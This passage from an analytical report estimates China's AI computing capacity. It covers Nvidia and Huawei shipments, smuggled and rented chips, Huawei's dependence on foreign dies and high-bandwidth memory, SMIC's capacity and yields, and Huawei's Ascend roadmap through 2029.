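|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | about 2.2 million | 55% | 678,000 | 34% |
| Huawei | about 812,000 | 20% | 572,000 | 28% |
| T-Head (Alibaba) | 265,000 | 7% | about 140,000 | 7% |
| Cambricon | 116,000 | 3% | about 100,000 | 5% |
| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | 116,000 | 3% | about 80,000 | 4% |
| All makers | about 4 million | 100% | 2.0 million | 100% |

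Nvidia's shipments fell by 44% from the first half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, while Huawei's rose from just over 300,000. Nine of the 11 Chinese chipmakers that IDC tracks also shipped more than they had a year earlier.

IDC did not tell Reuters which Nvidia models it counted or whether its total includes smuggled chips. Its numbers imply that about a million Nvidia accelerators reached China in the second half of 2025. Yet Nvidia reported only about $50 million of H20 sales for the quarter to October, which would buy roughly 4,000 chips at the average price Chinese buyers had paid before. Sales of the H200 had not begun. The rest must be weaker Nvidia products, older stock, smuggled chips or some mixture of these.

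The mix of chips matters because IDC counts slow and fast chips equally. In Epoch AI's model of Huawei's 2026 production, the average Ascend equals about 0.59 of an H100, so 572,000 Ascends equal about 336,000 H100s. The next table compares this with three possible mixes of Nvidia chips.

| If Nvidia's 678,000 chips were | Nvidia's H100-equivalents | Nvidia's share of the two companies' total |
|---|---|---|
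| all H20 | 101,000 | 23% |
| all H200 | 678,000 | 67% |
| half H20, half B200 | 822,000 | 71% |

Nvidia accounts for 54% of the two companies' combined chips. Its share of their combined computing power is higher than that if more than about a fifth of its chips were B200s and the rest were H20s, and lower if nearly all were H20s. US officials said in July 2026 that H200 exports had been minimal, so the second row is the least likely of the three.

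IDC's 34% probably understates how much Chinese companies rely on Nvidia. IDC counts shipments to China, so it leaves out the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, most of which are fast recent models. It also counts slow Chinese chips the same as faster ones. By ChinaTalk's figures, the average T-Head or Kunlunxin chip is equivalent to about 0.15 of an Nvidia H100 or less, and the average Cambricon chip to about 0.26. Nvidia's software is also more mature than Huawei's, so its customers usually get closer to the advertised speed.

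### Smuggled chips

Estimates of smuggling vary by more than a factor of ten. In July 2025, US officials thought that only about 25,000 restricted Nvidia chips had reached China, according to RCR Wireless' *China aims to deploy 115,000 Nvidia AI GPUs* (2025). The article also describes Chinese plans to install 115,000 such chips in the western region of Xinjiang, but these plans are not evidence that anyone obtained the chips.

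Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Smuggled chips would make up about a third of the computing power inside China at the middle estimate, and more than half at the top of the range.

The researchers estimated the total in two ways. First, they added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists said had been diverted or gone missing, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. They then reduced this for allegations that might be false and increased it for undiscovered cases, which gave about 530,000. Second, they multiplied the likely number of sellers in China by the likely volume each one handled, which gave about 700,000. The two estimates are not fully independent, because both used some of the same press reports.

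Most of the uncertainty comes from undiscovered cases. The researchers assume that investigators and reporters have found between 10% and 80% of the diverted chips, with 25% as the middle value. They chose 25% partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, so new evidence could easily change it. ChinaTalk's median estimate for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100-equivalents after a single indictment.

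That March 2026 indictment also makes the official figure of 25,000 look much too low. In the case, which is still before the courts, US prosecutors allege that a group connected with the server maker Supermicro sold about $2.5 billion of servers to a company in Southeast Asia, and that $510 million worth reached China in April and May 2025. That is about 16,000 chips at the average price in Epoch AI's table of cases.

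The highest and most recent estimate comes from SemiAnalysis. It believes that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia hardware has ended up in China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause*. The figure excludes chips that Nvidia designed for legal sale in China, such as the H20 and H800. SemiAnalysis also says the US Commerce Department has reached a similar conclusion.

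SemiAnalysis gave its figure as 1.5 gigawatts of electrical power and did not say how many chips that represents. Tom's Hardware assumes that the figure covers only the chips' own rated power. On that basis, it would be enough for 2.1 million H200s at 700 watts each, or 1.5 million B200s at 1,000 watts each. The H200s would equal 2.1 million H100-equivalents, and the B200s would equal 3.4 million. Either total is more than ChinaTalk found inside China from all sources.

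If the figure instead covers whole data centres, some of the power goes to other processors, networks and cooling. If these take half, the estimate falls to between 1.1 million and 1.7 million H100-equivalents. That overlaps with the upper end of Epoch AI's range for the end of 2025 and allows for more smuggling in 2026. This reading fits the other evidence better, but SemiAnalysis has not confirmed it.

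Direct physical evidence covers only a tiny part of these totals. Documents submitted to Chinese regulators in November 2026 list the serial number of a GB300 rack, which holds 72 of Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra chips, at a data centre in Shanghai. The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* reports that a Chinese company had used the rack as collateral for a loan. Shipping such a rack to China without a US licence has always been illegal.

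Smuggled chips may also do less work than their rated speed suggests. Nvidia says it does not service or repair restricted chips in China, and large clusters need regular repairs. ChinaTalk says it is unclear how well other engineers can do these repairs.

### Rented chips

Renting chips may give Chinese companies more computing power than any other source, and it was usually legal until the remote-access rule of November 2026. In December 2025 Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200 chips, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Those chips provide about as much computing power as 34,000 H100s, so reaching ChinaTalk's estimate of a million H100-equivalents would take about 30 contracts of that size.

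ChinaTalk built its estimate from data centres that Chinese companies use abroad. The number of chips is public for a few of these, but ChinaTalk had to assume a range for most. The largest unknown is a cluster in the Malaysian state of Johor that the American company Oracle runs for ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. ChinaTalk then scaled up the total to allow for unreported rentals. The four big American cloud companies would not say what share of their computing power serves Chinese firms.

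King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, gives a wider range, from 670,000 to about 9 million H100-equivalents. The lower figure comes from rentals that journalists have reported. For the upper figure, she started with the 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide between 2022 and 2025, then subtracted chips that went to China or to companies that do not rent them out, and chips reserved for leading American AI developers.

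The upper figure is the most that was available, and China could have reached it only by renting nearly all the world's spare capacity. King thinks the true amount is probably near 670,000, which would still add more than 60% to the computing power Chinese companies own.

The Carnegie Endowment reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models in Southeast Asian data centres. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use chips rented abroad for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data over long distances. That delay should matter little, since the chips in a training cluster exchange most of their data with each other, inside the same building. Chinese restrictions on sending data abroad are probably a bigger obstacle, especially for services that handle users' personal information.

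Rented chips are also the easiest to lose, because a provider in Malaysia can end a customer's access within minutes, while a smuggled H200 in Shanghai keeps running regardless of US policy. Many Chinese customers have signed contracts for five to seven years, according to the Carnegie Endowment, and the November rule puts the larger ones at risk.

### Foreign parts inside Huawei's chips

Chinese-designed chips account for about 904,000 of ChinaTalk's total of 2.8 million H100-equivalents, and Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C make up 700,000 of those. Ascend buyers do not need Nvidia, but Huawei could not have made most of these chips without foreign suppliers.

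In a teardown of Huawei's 910C cited by Epoch AI, analysts found logic dies from TSMC and HBM from Samsung and SK Hynix. This is the clearest evidence of dependence on foreign parts, but a teardown covers only a few samples, and SMIC also makes dies for the 910C. To judge how common the foreign parts were, we need to know how many of them Huawei had.

Patel, Kourabi and colleagues at SemiAnalysis (2025) estimate in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC, in breach of US export controls. Epoch AI values the wafers containing those dies at roughly $500 million. The Ascend 910B chip uses one die and the 910C uses two. Patel and colleagues put Huawei's shipments at 507,000 chips in 2024, most of them 910Bs, and 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 were 910Cs.

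All of these chips needed at most 2.2 million dies, or 2.8 million if Huawei lost a fifth of the chips during packaging, as Epoch AI assumes. The TSMC stockpile could therefore have supplied the dies for every Ascend that Huawei shipped in those two years. It probably did not, because SMIC was also producing dies by then, but Huawei did not need SMIC's dies until the stockpile ran low. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected that to happen within nine months.

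The stockpile of memory was just as large. Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks of HBM before the US controls took full effect at the end of 2024, and 11.4 million of them came from Samsung. Samsung shipped 7 million of those in the month between the announcement of the controls and the deadline. A 910C needs eight stacks of 16 gigabytes each, so 13 million are enough for 1.6 million chips.

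Since CXMT had shipped very little HBM by late 2025, practically every Ascend 910B and 910C sold by then must have contained foreign memory, regardless of who made the logic dies. Counting these chips along with the three foreign sources, about 93% of ChinaTalk's total depends on foreign hardware. The other 7% comes from smaller Chinese designers such as T-Head and Cambricon, whose chips may also contain foreign memory or dies, so 93% could be too low.

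A falling share of new chips depends on foreign memory. In Epoch AI's estimate for 2026, about 510,000 of 1.5 million Ascends would use foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The stockpile left at the start of the year was enough for about 280,000 910Cs, memory smuggled in 2025 was enough for another 150,000, and a smaller flow of newly smuggled memory would supply the rest. The other Ascends would use Chinese memory, most of it a slower kind. Epoch AI inferred the smuggled quantities from unusual jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors, and it calls this part of its estimate highly speculative.

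Patel and colleagues argued that China would have no AI chip industry of its own without foreign HBM, and that Huawei could not make a million Ascends in 2026. Huawei shipped 572,000 in the first half of the year, which suggests that they were too pessimistic. It did so partly by using up old stock and partly by accepting slower memory, which Patel and colleagues had considered unsuitable for leading language models.

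### The rest of the server

An AI server also needs central processors (CPUs), which run the operating system and prepare data for the accelerators, and switch chips, which direct traffic between machines. Huawei designs both, but Patel and colleagues believe TSMC has made Huawei's newest data-centre CPU, the Kunpeng 930, on its 5 nm process, as well as the switch chips in Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system. They also think Huawei was stockpiling the network equipment. To replace these parts, Huawei would need SMIC to make them on the same scarce production lines as its Ascend accelerators.

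Optical parts matter more to Huawei than to Nvidia. Nvidia joins 72 accelerators in one rack with copper cables. Huawei makes up for slower chips by joining more of them. Its CloudMatrix has 384 across 16 racks, and copper cannot carry such fast signals that far, so Huawei converts them to light and sends them through glass fibre. There is little public evidence on who supplies the lasers and chips for these optical links.

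Chinese companies now advertise entire clusters as domestic. Global Times reports that Sugon, a Chinese computer maker, opened a cluster of 100,000 accelerators in July 2026 and calls it fully domestic, including its chips, storage and network. The newspaper describes the chips as "Chinese-designed", which would also be true of a Huawei Ascend chip with dies from Taiwan's TSMC and memory from South Korea's Samsung.

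### China's own limits on Nvidia purchases

Nvidia's sales in China are falling partly because of Chinese policy. Companies need the Chinese government's approval to import even the Nvidia chips that Washington allows, as Baptista and Pan report. The government has also pushed public agencies and companies to buy Chinese chips, according to Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market* (2026). IFP, an American think tank, expects the government to keep pushing Chinese chips through purchasing rules and limits on foreign chips in critical infrastructure, whatever the United States decides to sell.

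Because of these limits, imports are a poor measure of how much China needs foreign chips. When Chinese companies appeared to lose interest in the H20 in 2025, Patel and colleagues attributed this to government pressure on the large technology firms. They predicted that the government would relent once Huawei ran out of foreign HBM, and thought it might also be waiting for a better chip. Both explanations fit what happened in August 2026, when China began to admit the faster H200 as Huawei's HBM stocks were running down.

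Companies' behavior when they can avoid the limits is better evidence of demand. Buyers of smuggled Nvidia servers have paid 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, according to Epoch AI. They bought over $1 billion worth of restricted chips in the three months after the H20 ban of April 2025. Other companies rented hundreds of thousands of H100-equivalents abroad. They would have had little reason to do either if enough Chinese chips of similar quality had been available.

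Chinese chips may still be useful even though some buyers pay high black-market prices for Nvidia's. Epoch AI compares Nvidia's B300, at roughly $40,000, with Huawei's Ascend 950DT, at an assumed $20,000. Per dollar, the B300 does about 3.4 times as many 4-bit calculations and has the same memory speed. At double the price, a smuggled B300 still does 1.7 times as many calculations per dollar but has only half the memory speed per dollar. The Ascend would then be the better buy for some kinds of work, if Huawei had one to sell and the software ran well on it.

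Chinese demand for AI chips also far exceeds what Chinese chipmakers can supply. Global Times, a state newspaper that otherwise celebrates the industry's progress, cites an estimate by a Chinese research group, Dadao Times Think Tank, that China accounts for 20% to 30% of world demand for AI chips but only 6% of supply. IDC expects total accelerator shipments in China to grow by 19% in 2026, even as shipments of graphics processors, the type Nvidia makes, fall by 9%. Chinese chips therefore account for the growth, but some of their buyers would rather have bought Nvidia's.

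## What limits the number of AI chips China can make?

The shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is probably the main limit on China's output of its best AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 1.5 million Ascend processors in 2026, which together will have less than 4% of the computing power of the chips Nvidia will ship. China is also short of factory capacity for logic dies, the parts of a chip that do the calculations, and analysts disagree about which shortage matters more.

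A chipmaker needs working logic dies, memory and a packaging line to join them, so whichever is scarcest limits its output. Suppose Huawei has enough dies for 2 million chips, enough memory for 500,000 and enough packaging capacity for 1 million. It can start only 500,000 packages, and more dies would not raise that number. If a fifth of the packages fail, it has 400,000 chips to sell.

### Logic dies

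SMIC is China's only contract chipmaker with a 7 nm-class process, according to *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026). In what they called a conservative estimate, Patel and colleagues wrote in September 2025 that SMIC could process 45,000 wafers a month at 7 nm or finer by the end of that year. They expected 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027.

Smaller dies mean more usable dies per wafer, because more of them fit and a larger share work. The table applies the formula for random defects, e^(−DA), at the same illustrative density as before, 0.2 defects per square centimetre.

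| | Ascend 910C die | Ascend 950 die |
|---|---|---|
| Area | 665 mm² | 400 mm² |
| Average defects per die | 0.2 × 6.65 = 1.33 | 0.2 × 4.00 = 0.80 |
| Yield | 26% | 45% |
| Dies that fit on a 300 mm wafer | about 80 | about 143 |
| Working dies per wafer | about 21 | about 64 |

The smaller die gives Huawei three times as many working dies per wafer and nearly twice as much working silicon in total, although each chip has less computing power.

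At these yields, SMIC has plenty of capacity for Ascends. If a fifth of the packages fail, making 1.5 million Ascends in a year would take about 7,700 wafers a month, or 13% of SMIC's estimated capacity for 2026. At 0.5 defects per square centimetre, the same output would take about 42,000 wafers a month, or 71%. SMIC does not publish its defect density. Epoch AI gives an illustrative yield of 70% for a Huawei phone processor with a die of 137 square millimetres. That implies about 0.26 defects per square centimetre, at which the same number of Ascends would take about 18% of SMIC's capacity.

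Huawei's AI chips have to share these wafers with its phone processors and with other companies' AI chips. At a 70% yield, 40 million phone processors would take roughly another 10,000 wafers a month. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) describes SMIC's limited capacity as a more immediate constraint on Chinese AI chips than the ability to design them.

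James reports that SMIC used 93.7% of its capacity in the second quarter of 2026 and was raising prices. This is weaker evidence of a shortage of AI chip capacity than it appears, because the 93.7% figure covers all of SMIC's fabs, including those that make much simpler chips. In the third quarter, demand for power chips, specialty memory and controllers grew faster than SMIC expected, according to Global Times' *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*. Few of these chips need a 7 nm process.

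SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, expects the shortage of computing chips to last longer than the memory shortage. He said the supply of AI-related memory might roughly match demand after mid-2028, while computing chips could remain scarce. Zhao benefits if customers expect a shortage, since SMIC is raising its prices.

New capacity could ease the problem. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) considers a scenario in which Chinese foundries such as SMIC double their wafer capacity. Patel and colleagues cited reports that fabs they believe Huawei owns could together out-produce SMIC by 2026. There is little sign of that so far, and Huawei's Richard Yu still described China's advanced capacity as very limited that autumn.

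### Why high-bandwidth memory is hard to make

HBM starts as ordinary memory dies. The manufacturer etches deep holes through each die and fills them with copper so that signals can pass straight up and down. It then grinds the wafers until they are tens of micrometres thick, stacks eight or more dies and bonds them together. The dies can crack, warp or overheat, and one bad layer can ruin the whole stack.

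CXMT loses most of its HBM before it is finished. *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (Wang, Xie and Patel, 2026) assumes that 35% of its dies for eight-layer HBM3 work and that 70% of production survives stacking and packaging, for an overall yield of about 25%. Taller stacks would lower the yield further. If every layer is equally likely to fail, a 70% stacking and packaging yield on eight layers means that each layer succeeds about 96% of the time, so the same yield for 12 layers would be only 59%.

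CXMT also has a financial reason to make ordinary memory instead of HBM. Wang and colleagues calculate that a wafer of ordinary memory holds more than three times as many bits as a wafer of HBM, and ordinary memory was so expensive in early 2026 that CXMT's operating margin reached 70%. At the end of 2025, CXMT used only about 5,000 of its 265,000 wafers a month for HBM. Wang and colleagues expect this to rise to 30,000 by the end of 2026 and 100,000 in 2028, partly because they think the Chinese government will push CXMT to make more. CXMT has made no public commitment on this scale, and the prospectus for its 2026 share offering does not mention HBM.

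### Chinese HBM at the end of 2026

CXMT is behind schedule on HBM3 but may be early with the next generation, HBM3E. In October 2025, DIGITIMES's *CXMT, Huawei align on HBM3 ahead of China's 2026 AI memory leap* reported that CXMT had sent HBM3 samples to Huawei, planned to mass-produce HBM3 in 2026 and expected to finish developing HBM3E in 2027. The HBM3 date kept slipping, and an industry source quoted in Mujtaba's *China's Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock* thought mass production in 2026 unlikely.

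CXMT then decided to start limited production of HBM3E by the end of 2026, according to *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*, a Reuters report published by The Standard in October. Only 20% to 30% of its output was usable, compared with around 70% at South Korea's SK Hynix. In tests, CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's older HBM3. Wang and colleagues had thought CXMT might skip HBM3 because customers would want something faster by 2027, so the delay may be partly deliberate.

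No Chinese company could make HBM in volume by November 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026*.

| Company | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| CXMT | HBM3E samples with several AI chip designers; packaging plant in Shanghai due by the end of the year |
| XMC | HBM line for 3,000 wafers a month under construction since early 2024; no confirmed production |
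| YMTC | mainly flash memory; still testing ordinary DRAM |
| Fujian Jinhua | older DDR4 memory, about 90% of it for Huawei; no proven HBM |
| SwaySure | DRAM factory under construction |

The shortage has raised costs for Chinese chip designers. Reuters' sources said HBM from unofficial channels could cost several times the normal price. Wang and colleagues describe one such channel, in which intermediaries ship partly assembled modules that do not count as finished AI chips, and Chinese companies remove the HBM for their own processors. Huawei raised the price of its Ascend 950DT by 60% and blamed tight component supply, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026).

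### Why the Ascend 950PR uses slower memory

Huawei makes the Ascend 950 in two versions that use the same logic dies. The 950PR has 128 gigabytes of memory with a bandwidth of 1.6 terabytes per second, while the 950DT has up to 144 gigabytes with a bandwidth of 4 terabytes per second.

Huawei can sell a chip with slow memory because a language model runs in two stages, which use memory differently. In the first, called prefill, the model processes many words of the user's prompt at once, so the chip does a lot of arithmetic with each piece of data it reads from memory. In the second, called decode, the model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The chip has to read the model's parameters from memory again for each token, so slow memory leaves its arithmetic units idle. Huawei designed the 950PR for prefill and keeps its scarce HBM for the 950DT, which handles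 decode and training.

Sources disagree about what kind of memory the 950PR uses. Huawei calls it HiBL 1.0, and Converge Digest and Tom's Hardware describe it as HBM. Epoch AI thinks it is closer to LPDDR, the memory used in phones, because a purported photograph of the chip shows the memory too far from the logic dies for HBM. The quantities also support Epoch AI's view, since Huawei reportedly planned to ship 750,000 950PRs in 2026. Those chips need 96 million gigabytes of memory, about four times the Chinese HBM that Epoch AI expects to end up in Huawei's chips that year.

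The slower memory also limits the 950PR less than it would limit a faster chip. The 950PR has about a third more memory bandwidth per unit of 4-bit computing power than Nvidia's B300.

### Packaging

Packaging does not appear to be limiting Huawei yet. Chinese companies such as JCET, Tongfu and Huatian have decades of experience in it. But each failed package wastes good dies and memory.

Huawei's chips will get harder to make if the company follows its plans. It wants the Ascend 970, planned for 2028, to do 3.6 times as many calculations as the 950, but SMIC's next process will probably fit only about 20% more transistors into the same area. Most of the improvement therefore has to come from larger dies or more dies in each package. If Huawei doubled the number of parts in a package and each was as likely to fail as before, the 80% packaging yield that Epoch AI assumes for the 910C would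 fall to 64%.

### Huawei's output in 2026

Epoch AI bases its estimate of Huawei's 2026 production on the available memory. It counts each Ascend 950 as about half an H100 and each older 910C as about 0.8 of one, because the 910C has larger dies.

| Memory | Chip | Units | H100-equivalents, approximate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slower memory, probably from CXMT | 950PR | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Foreign HBM from old stock and 2025 smuggling | 910C | 430,000 | 340,000 |
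| Chinese HBM | 950DT | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| HBM smuggled in 2026 | 950DT | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million | 880,000 |

Nvidia's 5.9 million chips add up to 23 million H100-equivalents over the same year. Huawei makes about a quarter as many chips, each with about a seventh of the computing power, so its total is just under 4% of Nvidia's. At the extremes of Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges, the figure reaches 6%. Epoch AI assumes elsewhere that Huawei accounts for about 80% of the computing power of Chinese designers' AI chips, which would put China's total at about 1.1 million H100-equivalents.

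The figure of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM in 2026 now looks too optimistic. Those chips would need nearly a million working HBM stacks, and in late October CXMT was only preparing for limited HBM3E production. Without them, Huawei's total would fall to about 760,000 H100-equivalents, or 3.3% of Nvidia's, so the comparison would hardly change.

The overall figure of 1.5 million also depends on Huawei shipping about 930,000 accelerators between July and December, up from 572,000 between January and June by IDC's count. Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million, according to the Wall Street Journal, as cited by Epoch AI.

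### What the 2025 forecast got right and wrong

In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected Huawei's output of Ascend AI chips to fall from 805,000 that year to around 300,000 in 2026 unless it obtained more foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM). By the middle of 2026, Huawei had already made nearly twice as many as they forecast for the whole year.

Patel and colleagues' estimate of Chinese HBM production has held up better. They thought CXMT would make about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 Ascend 910Cs. That is close to Epoch AI's figure of 240,000 950DTs, though it may prove too high. The forecast failed because of the slower memory and the leftover foreign HBM, which they had expected to run out by the end of 2025.

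Huawei's own plans from the same month were cautious too. Citing Bloomberg, RCR Wireless' *Huawei to double output of Ascend AI chips* describes a target of 600,000 Ascend 910Cs in 2026 and up to 1.6 million dies across all models. If Huawei ships 1.5 million chips with two dies each, it will have used 3 million dies, nearly twice that maximum.

Patel and colleagues also predicted that SMIC would no longer hold back Ascend production after 2025. This is harder to judge. HBM is clearly scarce, but the 950PR doesn't need any, so logic dies, ordinary memory or packaging must limit its production. Huawei could therefore be short of logic dies for the 950PR and HBM for the other version of the 950.

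### The gap in 2028

For later years, Epoch AI asks how much Huawei could make using only Chinese HBM, excluding smuggled and slower memory. It splits the gap between Huawei and Nvidia into two factors, how much usable HBM each company has and how much computing power each gets per gigabyte.

| Nvidia's advantage over Huawei | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Computing power per gigabyte | 2.7 times | 9 times |
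| Total computing power | about 200 times | about 100 times |
| Huawei's output as a share of Nvidia's | 0.5% | 1% |

Multiplying the two gaps for 2028 (11 × 9 = 99) gives Huawei a total output of about 1% of Nvidia's. Huawei would make about 1 million H100-equivalents and Nvidia nearly 100 million. Huawei's memory supply improves quickly, but Nvidia's chips improve too. Most of Nvidia's output in 2028 will be the Rubin Ultra, which Epoch AI expects to do 38 quadrillion 4-bit operations per second with 256 gigabytes of memory. Huawei's Ascend 960DT will do 4 quadrillion with 288 gigabytes.

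The 11-fold memory gap rests on several assumptions. Epoch AI uses SemiAnalysis's forecast of CXMT's HBM capacity and assumes that Huawei gets 75% of it in 2026 and 65% in 2028, as other Chinese designers compete for more. It adds a tenth for XMC, all of which goes to Huawei, and allows five months between starting a memory wafer and finishing a chip. It also assumes that Nvidia gets 44% of the world's HBM in 2028.

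Wang and colleagues estimate that CXMT will have 12% of the world's HBM wafers in 2028, which provides a check on these assumptions. Huawei's part of that, plus XMC's output, is about 9% of the world's wafers, so Nvidia would have about five times as many. Lower Chinese yields and the five-month delay have to account for the rest of the gap. The check is only partly independent because both estimates use SemiAnalysis's figures for CXMT.

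Nvidia's output is also uncertain. Early reports said the Rubin Ultra would have a terabyte of memory, while later ones said as little as 192 gigabytes. If each chip used more memory, Nvidia would make fewer chips and its lead over Huawei would be smaller. Even at the extremes of its ranges, Epoch AI finds that Nvidia produces more than 20 times as much computing power as Huawei, which keeps Huawei's share below 5%. Its central estimate of Huawei's share of memory bandwidth, which matters more for decode, is 3.2% in 2028.

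Smuggling could raise these figures but not close the gap. If Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM in 2028 as it got from Chinese makers, at a cost of more than $40 billion, its output would reach 11% of Nvidia's. Epoch AI considers smuggling on that scale implausible. In its optimistic scenario for Chinese memory production, Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, still less than a fifth of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028.

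### Huawei's faster roadmap

Huawei announced a faster schedule in September 2026, but Epoch AI's analysis uses the older one. The table takes the original dates from TrendForce's *Huawei Unveils Ascend 950 with In-House HBM in 2026* (2025) and the new dates and specifications from Tom's Hardware's *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs*. A petaflop is a quadrillion operations per second.

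| Chip | 2025 plan | 2026 plan | 8-bit petaflops | Memory, GB | Bandwidth, TB/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950DT | Q4 2026 | Q4 2026 | 1 | 144 | 4.0 |
| Ascend 960DT | Q4 2027 | Q1 2027 | 2 | 288 | 9.6 |
| Ascend 960PR | Q4 2027 | Q3 2027 | 2 | 192 | 2.4 |
| Ascend 970 | Q4 2028 | 2028 | 3.6 | 288 | 14.4 |
| Ascend 980 | – | 2029 | 7.2 | 384 | 38.4 |

The new schedule makes Huawei's individual chips more competitive than Epoch AI expected. Epoch AI had estimated that Nvidia's best chip would be 17.5 times as fast as Huawei's at 4-bit calculations in 2027, because Huawei would still be selling the 950 for most of the year. With the 960DT available from the first quarter, the ratio is about 9. It falls to just over 4 when the 960PR arrives, because Huawei has doubled that chip's planned 4-bit speed to 8 petaflops.

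If memory is the limit, a better chip does not increase the total computing power Huawei can produce. The 960DT does 8-bit arithmetic twice as fast as the 950DT but also needs twice as much memory. With a fixed supply of high-bandwidth memory, Huawei could make only half as many 960DTs as 950DTs, and their combined arithmetic speed would be the same.

The Ascend 970 would help more, because it does 1.8 times as much arithmetic as the 960DT with the same amount of memory. If Huawei released the 970 early enough to use all of its 2028 HBM in that chip, Nvidia's advantage in arithmetic per gigabyte of HBM would fall from 9 times to 5, and Huawei's output would rise from 1% of Nvidia's to just under 2%.

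The 960PR may do more to raise production volume. Its memory is only a quarter as fast as the 960DT's, which suggests that Huawei will again avoid HBM. Epoch AI saw no sign of this in the roadmap it studied. Each 960PR equals about one H100, so a million of them in 2028 would double Epoch AI's estimate for that year, to about 2% of Nvidia's output. SMIC's capacity to make logic dies would then matter more.

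There are also reasons to doubt the schedule. The 960DT's memory has to move 9.6 terabytes per second. According to Mujtaba, the Chinese packaging company JCET is aiming for 960 gigabytes per second from each HBM3E stack, so a 960DT would need ten of them. CXMT's first HBM3E is also slower than its foreign equivalents. Wang and colleagues are more hopeful, because Huawei and CXMT are working on custom HBM that could make up the difference. Huawei has not named the company that makes its memory. It also admits that it can't produce enough chips for the Chinese market. DeepSeek alone plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs at a data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to The Straits Times. That is half of Epoch AI's estimate for all 950DTs in 2026.

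### Larger clusters

Huawei is also building clusters much larger than the 384-chip CloudMatrix. Its Atlas 950 SuperPoD can link up to 8,192 chips. Together they provide 16,000 petaflops of 4-bit arithmetic, over six times as much as a rack of 72 Nvidia Rubin chips. Morgan Stanley analyst Charlie Chan thinks that designs like this, together with better packaging and software, are narrowing the effective gap with Nvidia.

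Huawei's SuperPoD groups 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a pod and eight pods in a full system. Data moving between distant chips shares connections that can become congested, whereas every chip in an Nvidia rack can exchange data with any other at full speed. The software must therefore keep most of the traffic between neighbouring chips. Epoch AI notes that Huawei has not published the measurements needed to tell how well this works.

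It is also unclear whether anyone uses the full-size Atlas 950. Huawei says the system is in large-scale commercial use, but the one it showed in July 2026 had only 1,024 accelerator cards. NDTV Profit's *Huawei Steps Up AI Chip Race With 11 New Chips* (2026) reports sales of more than 1,000 Atlas 950s, which at full size would contain over 8 million chips, more than five times Huawei's estimated production for 2026. City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up* (2026) says the thousand systems were older ones that use the 910C chip. With 384 chips each, they would contain about 384,000 chips, which fits Huawei's known output.

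Large clusters can help Huawei's customers get more work from their chips, but they do not increase production. All 1.5 million Ascends in the 2026 estimate would fill only about 180 full-size SuperPoDs. Liu Gang, a Chinese economist quoted in *China's chip push gains momentum* (Ma, 2026), similarly says that new chip designs are not enough if manufacturing capacity cannot keep up.

### LogicFolding

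In the longer term, Huawei plans to stack logic dies in its Ascend AI chips, as it already does in the processor of its Mate 90 Pro Max phone. Huawei reports that this technique, called LogicFolding, fits 54% more transistors into each square millimetre of the chip's footprint. It also claims a 41% reduction in power, but it measured this with the new chip running slower than the old one. Epoch AI expects the first Ascend with stacked logic in 2030.

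AI chips are much harder to stack than phone chips because their dies are larger. If 70% of phone dies work, about half of randomly paired dies make a good stack. At the same defect density, about 35% of dies the size of the Ascend 950's work, so only 12% of pairs do. For 800-square-millimetre dies, between 1% and 2% of pairs work. Huawei can avoid some of this waste by testing dies first and bonding only the good ones, but it still needs two good dies for every stack and can lose both if the bonding fails. Cooling is also harder, because an AI chip draws hundreds of watts and a phone processor draws around 10.

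Even if Huawei solves these problems, its stacked Ascend chips will need more of SMIC's wafers, as its stacked phone processors do. Nvidia is expected to stack logic dies in its Feynman chips in 2028, two years before Huawei, using much denser dies from TSMC.

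## Can Chinese chip factories run without foreign machines, software and materials?

Chinese factories cannot yet make advanced chips without foreign machines and materials. SMIC prints the circuits of Huawei's processors with lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML, using photoresist that comes almost entirely from foreign suppliers. Chinese toolmakers do much better in etching and deposition than in lithography. China has started testing its own lithography machines, but nobody has publicly shown that these machines can make chips in volume.

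### How DUV machines print lines finer than their limit

A lithography machine can only print lines down to a certain pitch, the distance from the start of one line to the start of the next. The smallest pitch is about half the wavelength of the light divided by the numerical aperture, a measure of how wide an angle of light the lens collects. Immersion DUV machines raise the aperture by putting a thin layer of water between the lens and the wafer.

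| | Immersion DUV | EUV |
|---|---|---|
| Wavelength | 193 nm | 13.5 nm |
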